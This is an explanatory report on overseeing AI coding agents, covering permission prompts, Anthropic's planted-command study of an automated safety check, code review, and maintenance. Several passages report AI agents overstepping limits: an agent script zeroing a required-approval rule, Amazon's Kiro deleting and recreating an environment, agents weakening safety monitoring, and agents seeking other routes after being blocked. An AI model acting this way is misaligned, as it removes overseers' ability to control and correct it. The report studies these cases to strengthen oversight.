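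The two disclosure measures, coverage and precision, are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent adds five libraries to the refund feature and lists four, three of which it actually added. Its coverage is 60%, because it disclosed three of the five libraries, and its precision is 75%, because three of the four it listed are correct. A firm that relies on the agent's own summary for security checks needs high coverage above all, because nobody will check a library that isn't on the list.

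The design has some weaknesses. The researchers plan to run each combination once, although they will first repeat one project five times and expand the study if the answers vary too much. The last hypothesis counts as supported if a single session names a wrong library, so a firm would learn very little from that result about how often to expect the error. None of the five programs involves a business with contracts, existing suppliers or a budget, which often settle such choices in practice.

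### Plans, decision records and automatic checks

Instructions work only if the agent follows them, so important choices need a second safeguard. One option is for the agent to present a plan before it writes any code. People reject plans more often than individual actions, and a plan is easier to change than finished code. Konrad and colleagues propose a short impact statement for this purpose. For refunds it might read: "Adds the payment provider's library, a table of refund attempts and a background job that retries failures. About 400 lines. New way to fail: a retry could pay twice." The technical lead can then question the background job within a minute, without having to find it in 400 lines of code.

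The plan should always list new libraries, new services, new places to store data, and anything the agent intends to write itself even though a well-known product already does the job. Nobody has tested the impact statement, and an agent may still depart from an approved plan halfway through.

Once someone has chosen, the choice goes into a decision record that later developers and agents can read. The record for the payment library might say that the firm rejected a library that works with several providers because the firm uses only one, and that it would reconsider if it added a second. The record should also name the person who decided.

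Agents already produce some of this material. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Fable 5 named a product that could later replace its custom code in 53 of 163 cases, and it named Redis for all 16 of its hand-written caches. Konrad and colleagues suggest extracting such reasons from the agent's logs to draft records automatically. A person should still confirm them, because a model can argue convincingly for either Prisma or Drizzle, and the reason it states may not be what produced the choice.

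Automatic checks don't depend on anyone's attention. An ordinary program can read every pull request and block it if code outside the payments folder imports the payment library, or if the project's dependencies include a library that isn't on the approved list, even one the agent never mentioned. The check has to run on every change because many small edits can erode a sound structure. Ghimire and Damian cite a team that ran such a check automatically and fixed the violations before each release. They also cite a test of ten checkers that found only 77% of dependencies on average, so code that passes may still contain violations.

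A firm with old code that breaks the rules should record the existing violations and block only new ones. Otherwise, the first run will fail everything and developers will switch the check off. The technical lead should have to sign any change to the approved list or the check, and the agent should not have permission to edit either.

These checks can miss code that the agent writes itself, which matters more as models write more of it. A list of approved libraries blocks an unapproved login library but lets through 300 lines of home-made login code, so a strict list may push the agent towards writing its own. Konrad and colleagues suggest size thresholds that trigger a review when a change adds much more code or many more files than expected. A firm can also require that any new code handling passwords, encryption or payments go to a named person, who first asks why the firm isn't using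 something that already exists.

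## Approving actions and reviewing code

Most organisations that use coding agents still rely on a person's approval at two points. A developer answers permission prompts while the agent works, and a reviewer accepts the pull request when it finishes. Each approval is a real decision only if the person could have refused and knew enough to do so. The evidence suggests that permission prompts do fairly badly by this standard, and it is mixed for code review.

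### What people approve and what they reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, someone who reads each one closely should approve about 97. But users are 13 times as likely to reject a plan as a single action. People who ask for a plan probably intend to examine it, and a rejection may only mean that they want a revision, but part of the difference surely comes from what users are shown in each case.

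An approval prompt usually shows a command without explaining its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it allows any code in that script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that plans and line-by-line edits give people the most information, yet most prompts in commercial products show one raw command.

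Suppose the cottage firm's agent wants to edit the settings file that holds the refund deadline. The developer sees a request to change a file inside the project, which is safe, and approves it. If a plan includes the line "customers can get a refund up to 24 hours before arrival", the business owner can reject that rule.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

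### The planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, in which a second model rather than the user checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

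Anthropic reports that the check alone stopped 800 commands and people alone stopped 6. The rest of the table follows from those numbers.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. People refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a firm would most want a second opinion. That 5% is only six commands, too few to say much about the difference, though the results suggest that commands that get past the check tend to get past people too.

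Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which is a reason for caution. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. People protecting their own work might do better, although the testers were probably more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. A check that blocked every command would score 100%, and the article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in these sessions.

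Data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring flagged in May and June, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its instructions.

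A firm would probably lose little safety by giving up routine approval prompts. But it would not gain control over the refund deadline, because the check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An edit that changes the deadline from 14 days to 24 hours is none of these, so the check would probably let it through, and someone would have to catch it in the plan or in review.

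### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

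Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise. They let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which takes better judgment than clicking "approve". The reasons for interrupting partly support this, since in 32% of cases people were supplying missing technical context or a correction.

Part of the increase in interruptions may be one kind of refusal replacing another, which would make it less reassuring. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The averages don't show whether the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who interrupt more. In separate data from companies that build on Anthropic's models, people were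 involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Better-aimed supervision seems the likelier explanation when a developer is watching the screen, but it can't apply to a run that nobody is watching. Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic describes, has research agents that work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the result. Nobody monitors the agents overnight, so oversight depends entirely on the limits, the plan and the review.

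A firm can test which explanation fits its own developers by reading 30 recent interruptions. The developers are supervising if most of the interruptions corrected something that mattered, but the firm shouldn't count them as oversight if most came from impatience.

### How much time a reviewer has

Suppose a team has five reviewer-hours a day. With 10 changes to review, each gets 30 minutes. If agents raise the number to 40, each gets 7.5 minutes. The team would need 20 reviewer-hours a day to give each change 30 minutes again.

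The changes may also get bigger. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that pull requests at Salesforce regularly grew beyond 20 files and 1,000 lines. A reviewer would have to read more than two lines a second to get through 1,000 lines in 7.5 minutes.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes a company whose merges on peak weekdays rose from about 30 to 74. Incidents rose roughly in proportion, so each change was about as risky as before, but the company had more failures to deal with. It now aims to make each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of failures steady.

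Review is also difficult for reasons other than volume. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analyses blog posts and Reddit threads by practitioners. Many wrote that polished code makes reviewers less careful, and that nobody can explain why the agent wrote the code as it did. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the problem with permission prompts, where a dangerous request can look much like a routine one.

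### How people review agents' pull requests

GitHub, the most widely used site for sharing code, records who commented on, approved and merged each change in public projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI and 16% had some human participation.

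People are not much more likely to review human pull requests than agents' pull requests. In projects that had both kinds, Duma and colleagues found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human ones, counting those with no review at all. However, about 26% of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% on human work. Some reviewers may also have read the code and approved it without comment, which this study would have counted as no review.

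Speed and self-approval are more worrying. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of agent cases and 57.6% of human ones.

However, some projects are stricter with agents than with people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests for performance fixes in the same projects. When nobody but the author had approved a pull request, projects merged 12% of those from agents and 61% of those from people. One project merged a deletion under a human's name but never approved the same deletion from a bot account.

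Researchers also disagree about whether scrutiny is weakening. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work in 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

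Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who were learning to trust good code would approve more but inspect just as closely. But they measured inspection by counting comments, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. They didn't measure whether the agents' code had improved, so the reviewers' growing trust may well have been justified.

Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to conflict with this. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human work. Both findings can be true, since more changes may be getting a review while each review becomes less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the result of their comparison of independent review reverses depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or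 as the author.

### When an agent submits the approval

Even a complete approval record may not show that a person decided anything. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) describes Bashi AI, a London startup where he leads two other engineers. The firm was preparing for a security audit and required someone other than a change's author to approve it. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding routine bot updates, met that rule. In 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

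Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had the agent pass it on, and sometimes left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In 57 of them, there were also signs that an agent had helped write the change, so what the record shows as two people checking each other's work may have been two agents.

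Agents could also change the approval rule. On 29 September, before the strict period began, a script run by an agent set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. This exception was deliberate, but an agent with the same access could have made one by accident.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the rules. He hasn't tested this combination. It takes little effort compared with trying to work out afterwards who decided.

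His two colleagues also said a review was useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. One found a test that had passed by luck and failed in three of five repeat runs. Reading the edits alone added little. A reviewer of the refund feature would learn more in ten minutes by cancelling test bookings 13 and 14 days before arrival than by reading the edits.

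### Ways to use five hours of review

The table compares several ways a team could use the same 300 minutes when it can't review all 40 changes properly. It assumes that eight of the changes are critical.

| Approach | Use of the 300 minutes | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Equal review | 7.5 minutes on each change | Anything that takes longer to find |
| Approving plans | 3 minutes on each plan and 4.5 on each change | Choices the agent makes after the plan |
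| Review by criticality | 30 minutes on each of the eight critical changes and an hour for the other 32 | Serious choices in changes that look minor |
| Sampling | 30 minutes on each of 10 random changes | Most faults in the 30 nobody picked |
| AI review with human appeal | 30 minutes on each of up to 10 disputes | Faults that the AI misses and nobody disputes |
| Limiting volume | 30 minutes on each of 10 changes while the rest wait | Little more than before agents, but work is slower |

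Approving plans suits decisions about rules and design, but it can't replace review, because the agent may not follow the plan.

Reviewing by criticality lets people spend their time on the changes that matter most. The team that builds Claude Code works roughly this way. According to Willison, people still review critical changes, while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". The hard part is deciding which changes are critical. If the agent sorts its own work, it also decides which of its decisions people see. The firm can instead reuse its default rule for unforeseen choices and treat as critical any change that affects money, personal data or what customers see.

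Sampling is poor protection against any single mistake, because a reviewer who reads 10 of 40 changes has only a one in four chance of seeing the bad one. But a firm can use sampling to estimate how often its other controls fail. If a team examines two routine changes a day for 20 working days and finds nothing serious, the true rate of serious faults is probably below about 7%. The team can examine changes after merging them, as long as it can undo them.

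AI can review every change quickly. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes the optimistic version of this, in which people judge whether each change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Manji's colleagues already work partly like this. One has agents read the code and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Over 95% of the AI comments were about improving code or finding defects, while people also asked questions, discussed testing and shared knowledge. A firm that drops human review loses those conversations, which help prevent cognitive debt.

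A right of appeal to a person helps when an AI reviewer blocks a good change, because the developer will complain, but nobody complains when it approves a bad one. The firm therefore also needs to check a sample of the changes the AI approves. This matters most when AI both contributes the code and reviews it, which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, call "closed-loop AI review". They add that a person may still have looked at such a change without their data showing it.

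Limiting volume is the least popular option, but it is the only one that gives reviewers back their 30 minutes for every change they accept. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Rather than rejecting AI-written changes outright, respondents wanted them to have a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond passing automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. A firm could keep pull requests that lack these out of the review queue and allow each developer only three open at a time. That returns some of the work to the person who started the agent. Requiring a senior engineer's signature, as Amazon has done for some changes, instead adds work for the firm's scarcest reviewers.

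The team with 40 changes could sensibly have people approve the plans for the eight critical changes and spend 30 minutes reviewing each result. These reviews take four hours. Whoever owns the product decision should provide the additional time for approving plans. After AI has reviewed all 32 routine changes, people can use the remaining hour to examine two of them, picked at random. If there are 15 critical changes tomorrow, seven should wait.

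### Signs of an empty approval

A manager can often spot empty approvals in records the firm already has. No single sign is proof, but two or three together justify a closer look.

- **Approval times stay the same whatever the size of the change.** A reviewer who takes four minutes over both 20 lines and 1,000 lines probably isn't reading the longer ones.
- **Nobody ever objects.** Reviewers at Bashi AI requested changes on about 5% of pull requests. At that rate, a run of 60 with no objection would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.
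- **Comments only repeat what the tests or the agent's summary already reported.** Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that the style of an agent's description is associated with how reviewers respond and whether the change goes in. Reviewers should start from the original request instead.
- **Conditions disappear.** One of Manji's colleagues approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure, and both went in without the fix. GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval, so a reviewer with a condition should request changes.
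- **The reviewer can't say what the change does for a customer.** Asking about one approval a week takes five minutes.

Low-effort approvals and infrequent rejections can have innocent explanations. At Bashi AI, many approvals took almost no effort because the reviewer had already approved the same edits and only the surrounding code had moved. A team that settles its disagreements at the planning stage will also reject less later.

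Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals and showing people how their approval rate has changed alongside later defects. A firm could also plant a known error in a test copy of a change, as Anthropic did, provided reviewers know that this happens from time to time. Only this check directly measures whether people notice problems. A target for rejections would be a mistake, because reviewers would start objecting to trivial details such as variable names.

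### When a supplier changes the default

Until August 2026, developers at a firm that kept Claude Code's default settings had to approve the tool's actions. In March, Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that the tool required approval before each file write and shell command by default, and that Team customers needed an administrator's approval to use auto mode. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different mode.

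If ten developers at such a firm each answered 50 prompts a day, about 500 daily decisions moved from its staff to Anthropic's classifier without anyone at the firm having to agree. Firms that had set their own default kept it.

By early December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions and for the code editor VS Code in recent versions, no longer only on certain plans. Two developers in the same company could start in different modes because only one had installed an update.

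The old default was Anthropic's choice too, and the planted-command experiment suggests that the new one stops more dangerous actions, so the firm may well be safer. But if the firm has told a client that a person approves every command, the change of default made that statement false. The default also doesn't account for which work the firm considers critical. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

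Suppliers don't always move decisions this way. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that administrators could turn on to let automated workflows run on its agent's changes without a person's approval. Since September, administrators have also been able to let GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, give approvals that count towards a project's required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says this is off by default and that administrators can restrict it to certain files. When another GitHub product began requesting Copilot reviews automatically in July, users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and GitHub (2026) reversed the default within three weeks.

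A firm should set every approval option explicitly, even if it likes the current default, because an update can change the default. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the starting mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Whoever checks new models for the firm should also read each agent's release notes. After an update, they can ask the agent to do something harmless that should require approval and check who is asked to approve it.

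## Maintenance and changes to running systems

People can approve every change to a system without ever deciding how the system should change overall. Once customers depend on the software, maintainers decide what to repair, restructure, retire, delete or leave alone, and when to upgrade a library. An AI agent asked to fix one fault may make several of these decisions in the process.

Suppose the cottage firm's developers send their agent four routine requests over a few months.

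| Request | What the agent does | What the firm has also decided |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the refunds page | Stores the totals for an hour | Support staff may quote an old amount |
| Fix the crash when a gift voucher has expired | Ignores the voucher and charges the card | Customers lose the voucher's value without warning |
| Update the payment library | Installs the newest version | Some older cards no longer work |
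| Remove unused code | Deletes a report that nobody has run for 90 days | The accountant has no year-end figures in January |

All four sound like routine maintenance, and each could pass its tests. When someone requests a new feature, people at least ask what they want, but a repair seems to have only one right answer, so they can easily miss that it involves a choice.

Deleting code is awkward because an agent can show that nobody has used it lately, but not that nobody will need it. Keeping old code rarely leads to complaints, so systems tend to grow unless someone has the authority to remove it.

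Small risks also add up. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking an older rule and nobody checks the old rules, the chance that they all still hold after 60 changes is about 55%.

### Whether agents follow old code or new intentions

In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to find out whether agents follow old code or what people now want when the two conflict. Most of the trials used a small task-management program with three files that handle tasks and three that handle projects. An agent had to add another function for tasks. The researchers picked six details that could be written in two ways, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text, and their hidden tests accepted both.

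Four agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models nearly always made the same choices when they had no examples to copy. When all six example files showed the opposite choices, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials, partly because the task told them to follow the existing conventions, as many projects ask of contributors.

The agents mostly copied the code closest to their change. They adopted a pattern in 96% of trials when only the three task files used it, but in 4% when only the three project files did. Which file contained the pattern could matter more than the number of examples. In one setting, an agent copied a pattern in 11 of 15 runs when it appeared in the file that lists tasks, but in none when it appeared in the other two task files instead.

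Agents can therefore treat an accidental choice in old code as the rule for new code nearby, and they may not pick up an improvement made elsewhere. If the cottage firm stops logging customers' names in its booking code, an agent adding to the gift voucher code may well keep logging them there.

Written instructions mostly solved the problem. When the researchers made all six files conflict with the pattern they wanted, agents without guidance never used that pattern in 60 trials. Agents shown an example of the pattern used it 38 times. Agents given a sentence that described the pattern and gave it priority over the existing code used it 59 times. In four real open-source projects, adding a similar rule to the context file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

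A team that bans a library its own code still imports in 107 places should therefore state that the ban overrides those examples. The experiment tested written rules on only two small choices and against far fewer examples, so it doesn't prove that this would work. But it suggests that anyone who can edit the context file can overrule years of earlier decisions with one sentence, so the firm should control who edits it.

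### Sixty changes to one program

Each of those trials involved a single change. In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, Sagenschneider (2026) had an agent make 60 successive changes to a sample program for a veterinary clinic. Each request added or revised a rule about registering pet owners, such as how to format phone numbers. The agent started every change in a fresh session, and its only record of earlier changes was the code itself.

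The experiment compared two architectures. In the version built with Spring, a widely used framework, the agent could add a rule as another statement in an existing function. In the version built with OfficeFloor, each rule was a new function connected to a chain of others. Sagenschneider tested five ways of guiding the agent and ran each combination of architecture and guidance ten times, for a total of 6,000 changes.

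The agent nearly always implemented the new rule correctly. Over the last 12 changes, the newest rule passed its own tests at least 98% of the time in every combination. But it often broke earlier rules, as the share of checks in which every rule so far still worked shows:

| Guidance | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| The change request alone | 27% | 33% |
| A request for well-structured code | 11% | 5% |
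| An automatic quality check that could trigger a rewrite | 31% | 17% |
| The formula for scoring structure | 3% | 28% |
| An AI reviewer | 3% | 13% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because most runs ended up near one extreme or the other. Removing two ambiguous tests raises most of the percentages by a few points. The agent never saw the tests, so a firm that runs all its old tests on every change should do much better.

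The AI reviewer commented on the structure of each change, and the first agent then revised its work. Ten runs are too few to prove that the review did harm, but nothing suggests that it protected the older rules. A reviewer told to look for broken rules might do better.

Guidance also changed the structure of the code. With the change request alone, 34% of all changes to the Spring version landed in one file. The scoring formula cut this to 12%. In the OfficeFloor version, the share stayed near 11% under every kind of guidance except the AI reviewer, which brought related functions together and raised it to 15%. A firm that adds AI review as a check may not realize that the reviewer also influences how the code is organized.

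It isn't clear which structure is better. Each change to the Spring version cost about 15 cents less and took 48 seconds less, and a fresh agent could recover slightly more of that version's rules from the code. Sagenschneider deserves credit for reporting this, since he is affiliated with OfficeFloor. He tested only one program per architecture, which is too few to judge either framework.

No combination ended with less complexity than it started with, which is unsurprising because none of the 60 requests asked the agent just to retire a rule.

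### Speed and complexity in real projects

Two studies have looked at what happens to open-source projects after they adopt AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in 806 projects that adopted Cursor with changes in 1,380 similar projects that didn't. For example, if warnings from automatic code checkers rose from 100 to 150 among adopters and from 100 to 115 among the others, the estimated effect would be a 30% increase, because 150 is 30% more than 115.

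Warnings rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 41%. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months. Further analysis suggested that the accumulated warnings and complexity slowed later work.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a similar method to study agents that submit whole pull requests. The agent was the first visible AI tool in 401 projects, while another 117 already used an AI code editor.

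| Average change | Agent was the first AI tool | Project already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the smaller group, only the rise in complexity is clearly more than chance.

Larger programs are usually more complex, but size does not seem to fully explain these results. He and colleagues found that complexity increased even after they allowed for changes in development speed, and it rose in the projects with AI editors even though those projects gained little speed. A stronger objection is that the results may not apply to current agents, because most of these projects adopted their tools by mid-2025 and agents have improved greatly since then. Adopters and non-adopters in the later study also differed somewhat before adoption.

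The percentages may therefore be out of date, but a firm can measure its own. Agents also reduce the work of restructuring code, so a team can now make repairs it would once have put off for years. Somebody still has to ask for these repairs, since feature requests rarely include cleanup.

### The December outage at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, had a 13-hour outage in a service that customers use to examine their costs. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them.

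Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about it. According to the Financial Times, Amazon said Kiro asks for authorisation by default but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

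The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The access settings allowed the agent to delete the environment, and it chose to do so, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done it. But correcting one engineer's permissions doesn't settle who should decide whether to repair a running system or replace it.

Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. Previously, one engineer working with an agent could change these systems without a second person's review.

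### What Amazon changed in 2026

Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in March, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times found that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that the reference was gone before staff met to discuss them (recounted in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted code changes (recounted in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*).

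Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But according to Roytburg, CNBC reported that the senior vice president in charge had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

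If the Financial Times is right, senior engineers gained the final say over AI-assisted changes. By Amazon's account, the company updated its guidance without changing anyone's authority. The peer-review rule that followed the December outage is better evidence that a company can take authority back, because Amazon itself announced it.

By Amazon's account of the wiki case, the tool only gave advice and a person acted on it, so limiting an agent to diagnosis would not have prevented that. Someone needed to check the advice against the running system, and someone should have retired the old wiki page.

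In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, criticised the idea that people can supervise agents by approving their actions one at a time. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him saying that people who do this start well but are "pretty quickly" doing a poor job. The planted-command experiment found much the same. Brandwine wants a named person to remain responsible for an agent throughout its work, even if that person doesn't approve each step. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs show which agent acted and on whose behalf. Amazon also uses fixed rules to ban destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions, and generates narrower limits for each task.

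Setting limits is compatible with peer review for production access, which should require far fewer decisions than approving every command. But it gives more power to whoever writes the limits and less to the people who answer approval prompts.

Amazon's last step was to change how it judges its engineers. The Financial Times had reported a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo in October about the company's revised guideline for software engineers. It recommends judging people by long-term outcomes and calls measures such as AI adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed". The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) quotes a later passage that calls it "a finding, not a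 failing" if an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools.

Engineers therefore gained some room to decide against using an agent, though probably not much. The memo still lets people consider usage figures, with care, when they think about their careers. Long-term outcomes are a fairer test of maintenance, because code that is quick to add looks good in a monthly count even if it proves hard to change a year later. According to the memo, however, these outcomes arrive late and are difficult to measure.

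### Permission to diagnose and permission to change

A firm can avoid some of Amazon's trouble by giving agents separate permissions for finding a fault and fixing it. An agent diagnosing a fault can read the code, the logs and a copy of the data with personal details removed, and can run tests away from the live system. To make a change, it needs a different account whose access covers one approved change and then expires. An agent should never simply inherit an engineer's permissions.

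Instructions alone can't keep diagnosis separate from changes to the live system. According to an October 2026 ABC News report, OpenAI disclosed that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent's diagnostic account should therefore be unable to change the live system, and none of the agent's accounts should be able to alter the logs or monitoring.

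Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. If they learn that they lack permission, they look for another way to do the same thing. He says explaining that the action would disrupt a live system works much better, though he gives no figures. A firm should both block the action and explain why, since the explanation may help the agent choose a better method and the block still works if it doesn't.

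After a diagnosis, the agent should report the cause, the evidence for it and at least two possible repairs, including what each could destroy. Before anyone acts on an important diagnosis, a person should check at least one piece of the evidence directly. For a failed refund, they could look up the payment in the provider's own records.

### Actions nobody can undo

The rule that an agent may propose an irreversible action but not decide on it needs a list of example actions, because the agent may be wrong about what it can undo. The list should also show how to make each action safer.

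| Action | Why it may be permanent | How to make it safer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or recreate a database | The newest data may exist nowhere else | Restore a fresh backup successfully first |
| Remove a field from customer records | Going back to the old code won't bring back the data | Stop using the field, but keep it for three months |
| Send refunds or emails | The firm can't easily get them back | Hold them in a queue until a person releases them |
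| Switch off a connection that other companies use | Their systems may fail in ways the firm can't see | Warn them, then switch it off for an hour as a trial |

Suppose a fault has damaged part of the cottage firm's table of refund attempts. The agent can repair the damaged entries or delete the table and build a new one. Replacing the table is quicker, leaves a clean table and passes every test, but it erases the software's only record of which refunds it has paid. If the software then repeats 40 refunds averaging £600, the firm could lose £24,000.

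An engineer can explain this risk, but the business owner has to accept it. The request for approval should specify exactly what will be lost, when someone last restored it from a backup, and how long the slower repair would take. Such requests should be rare, or the owner will soon approve them as readily as developers approve commands.

### Recording, rehearsing and reviewing changes

Most repairs don't need a full decision record, but a short note of the reason will help the next maintainer. The note might read, "We retry failed refunds three times because the provider's service drops connections. Remove this once the provider fixes the fault, and don't copy it elsewhere." The last instruction matters because agents tend to copy nearby code, which can spread the workaround.

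A firm should also rehearse going back to the previous version, because restoring the old code may not undo changes to the data. Suppose a new version goes live at noon and stores refunds in a new format. At three o'clock the firm finds a fault and returns to the old version, which can't read the 30 refunds made since noon. Restoring the noon backup would lose them. If the firm had rehearsed on a copy, it would have found this problem in time to write a program to convert the refunds to the old format. The engineer on duty should be able to order a rehearsed reversal without waiting for approval.

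Once a quarter, the firm should compare the whole system with the version from three months earlier. Someone can carry out the same 20 customer tasks, such as cancelling a booking or paying with an expired voucher, on test copies of both versions. The business owner should be able to explain every difference. This would catch the lost voucher value, which came from a change that looked like a minor repair when a developer approved it.

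The technical lead can then check how complexity and warnings have changed, which workarounds are no longer needed, and whether anyone has weakened or deleted an old test. Agents should not be able to edit the tests that protect the owner's decisions. If complexity has risen by 20% while the product does little more than before, the next quarter's plan should include time for restructuring.

The owner should also decide what to retire. An agent can list everything nobody has used since the last review, but that list may include a year-end report the accountant still needs, so someone needs to ask the accountant before deleting it.

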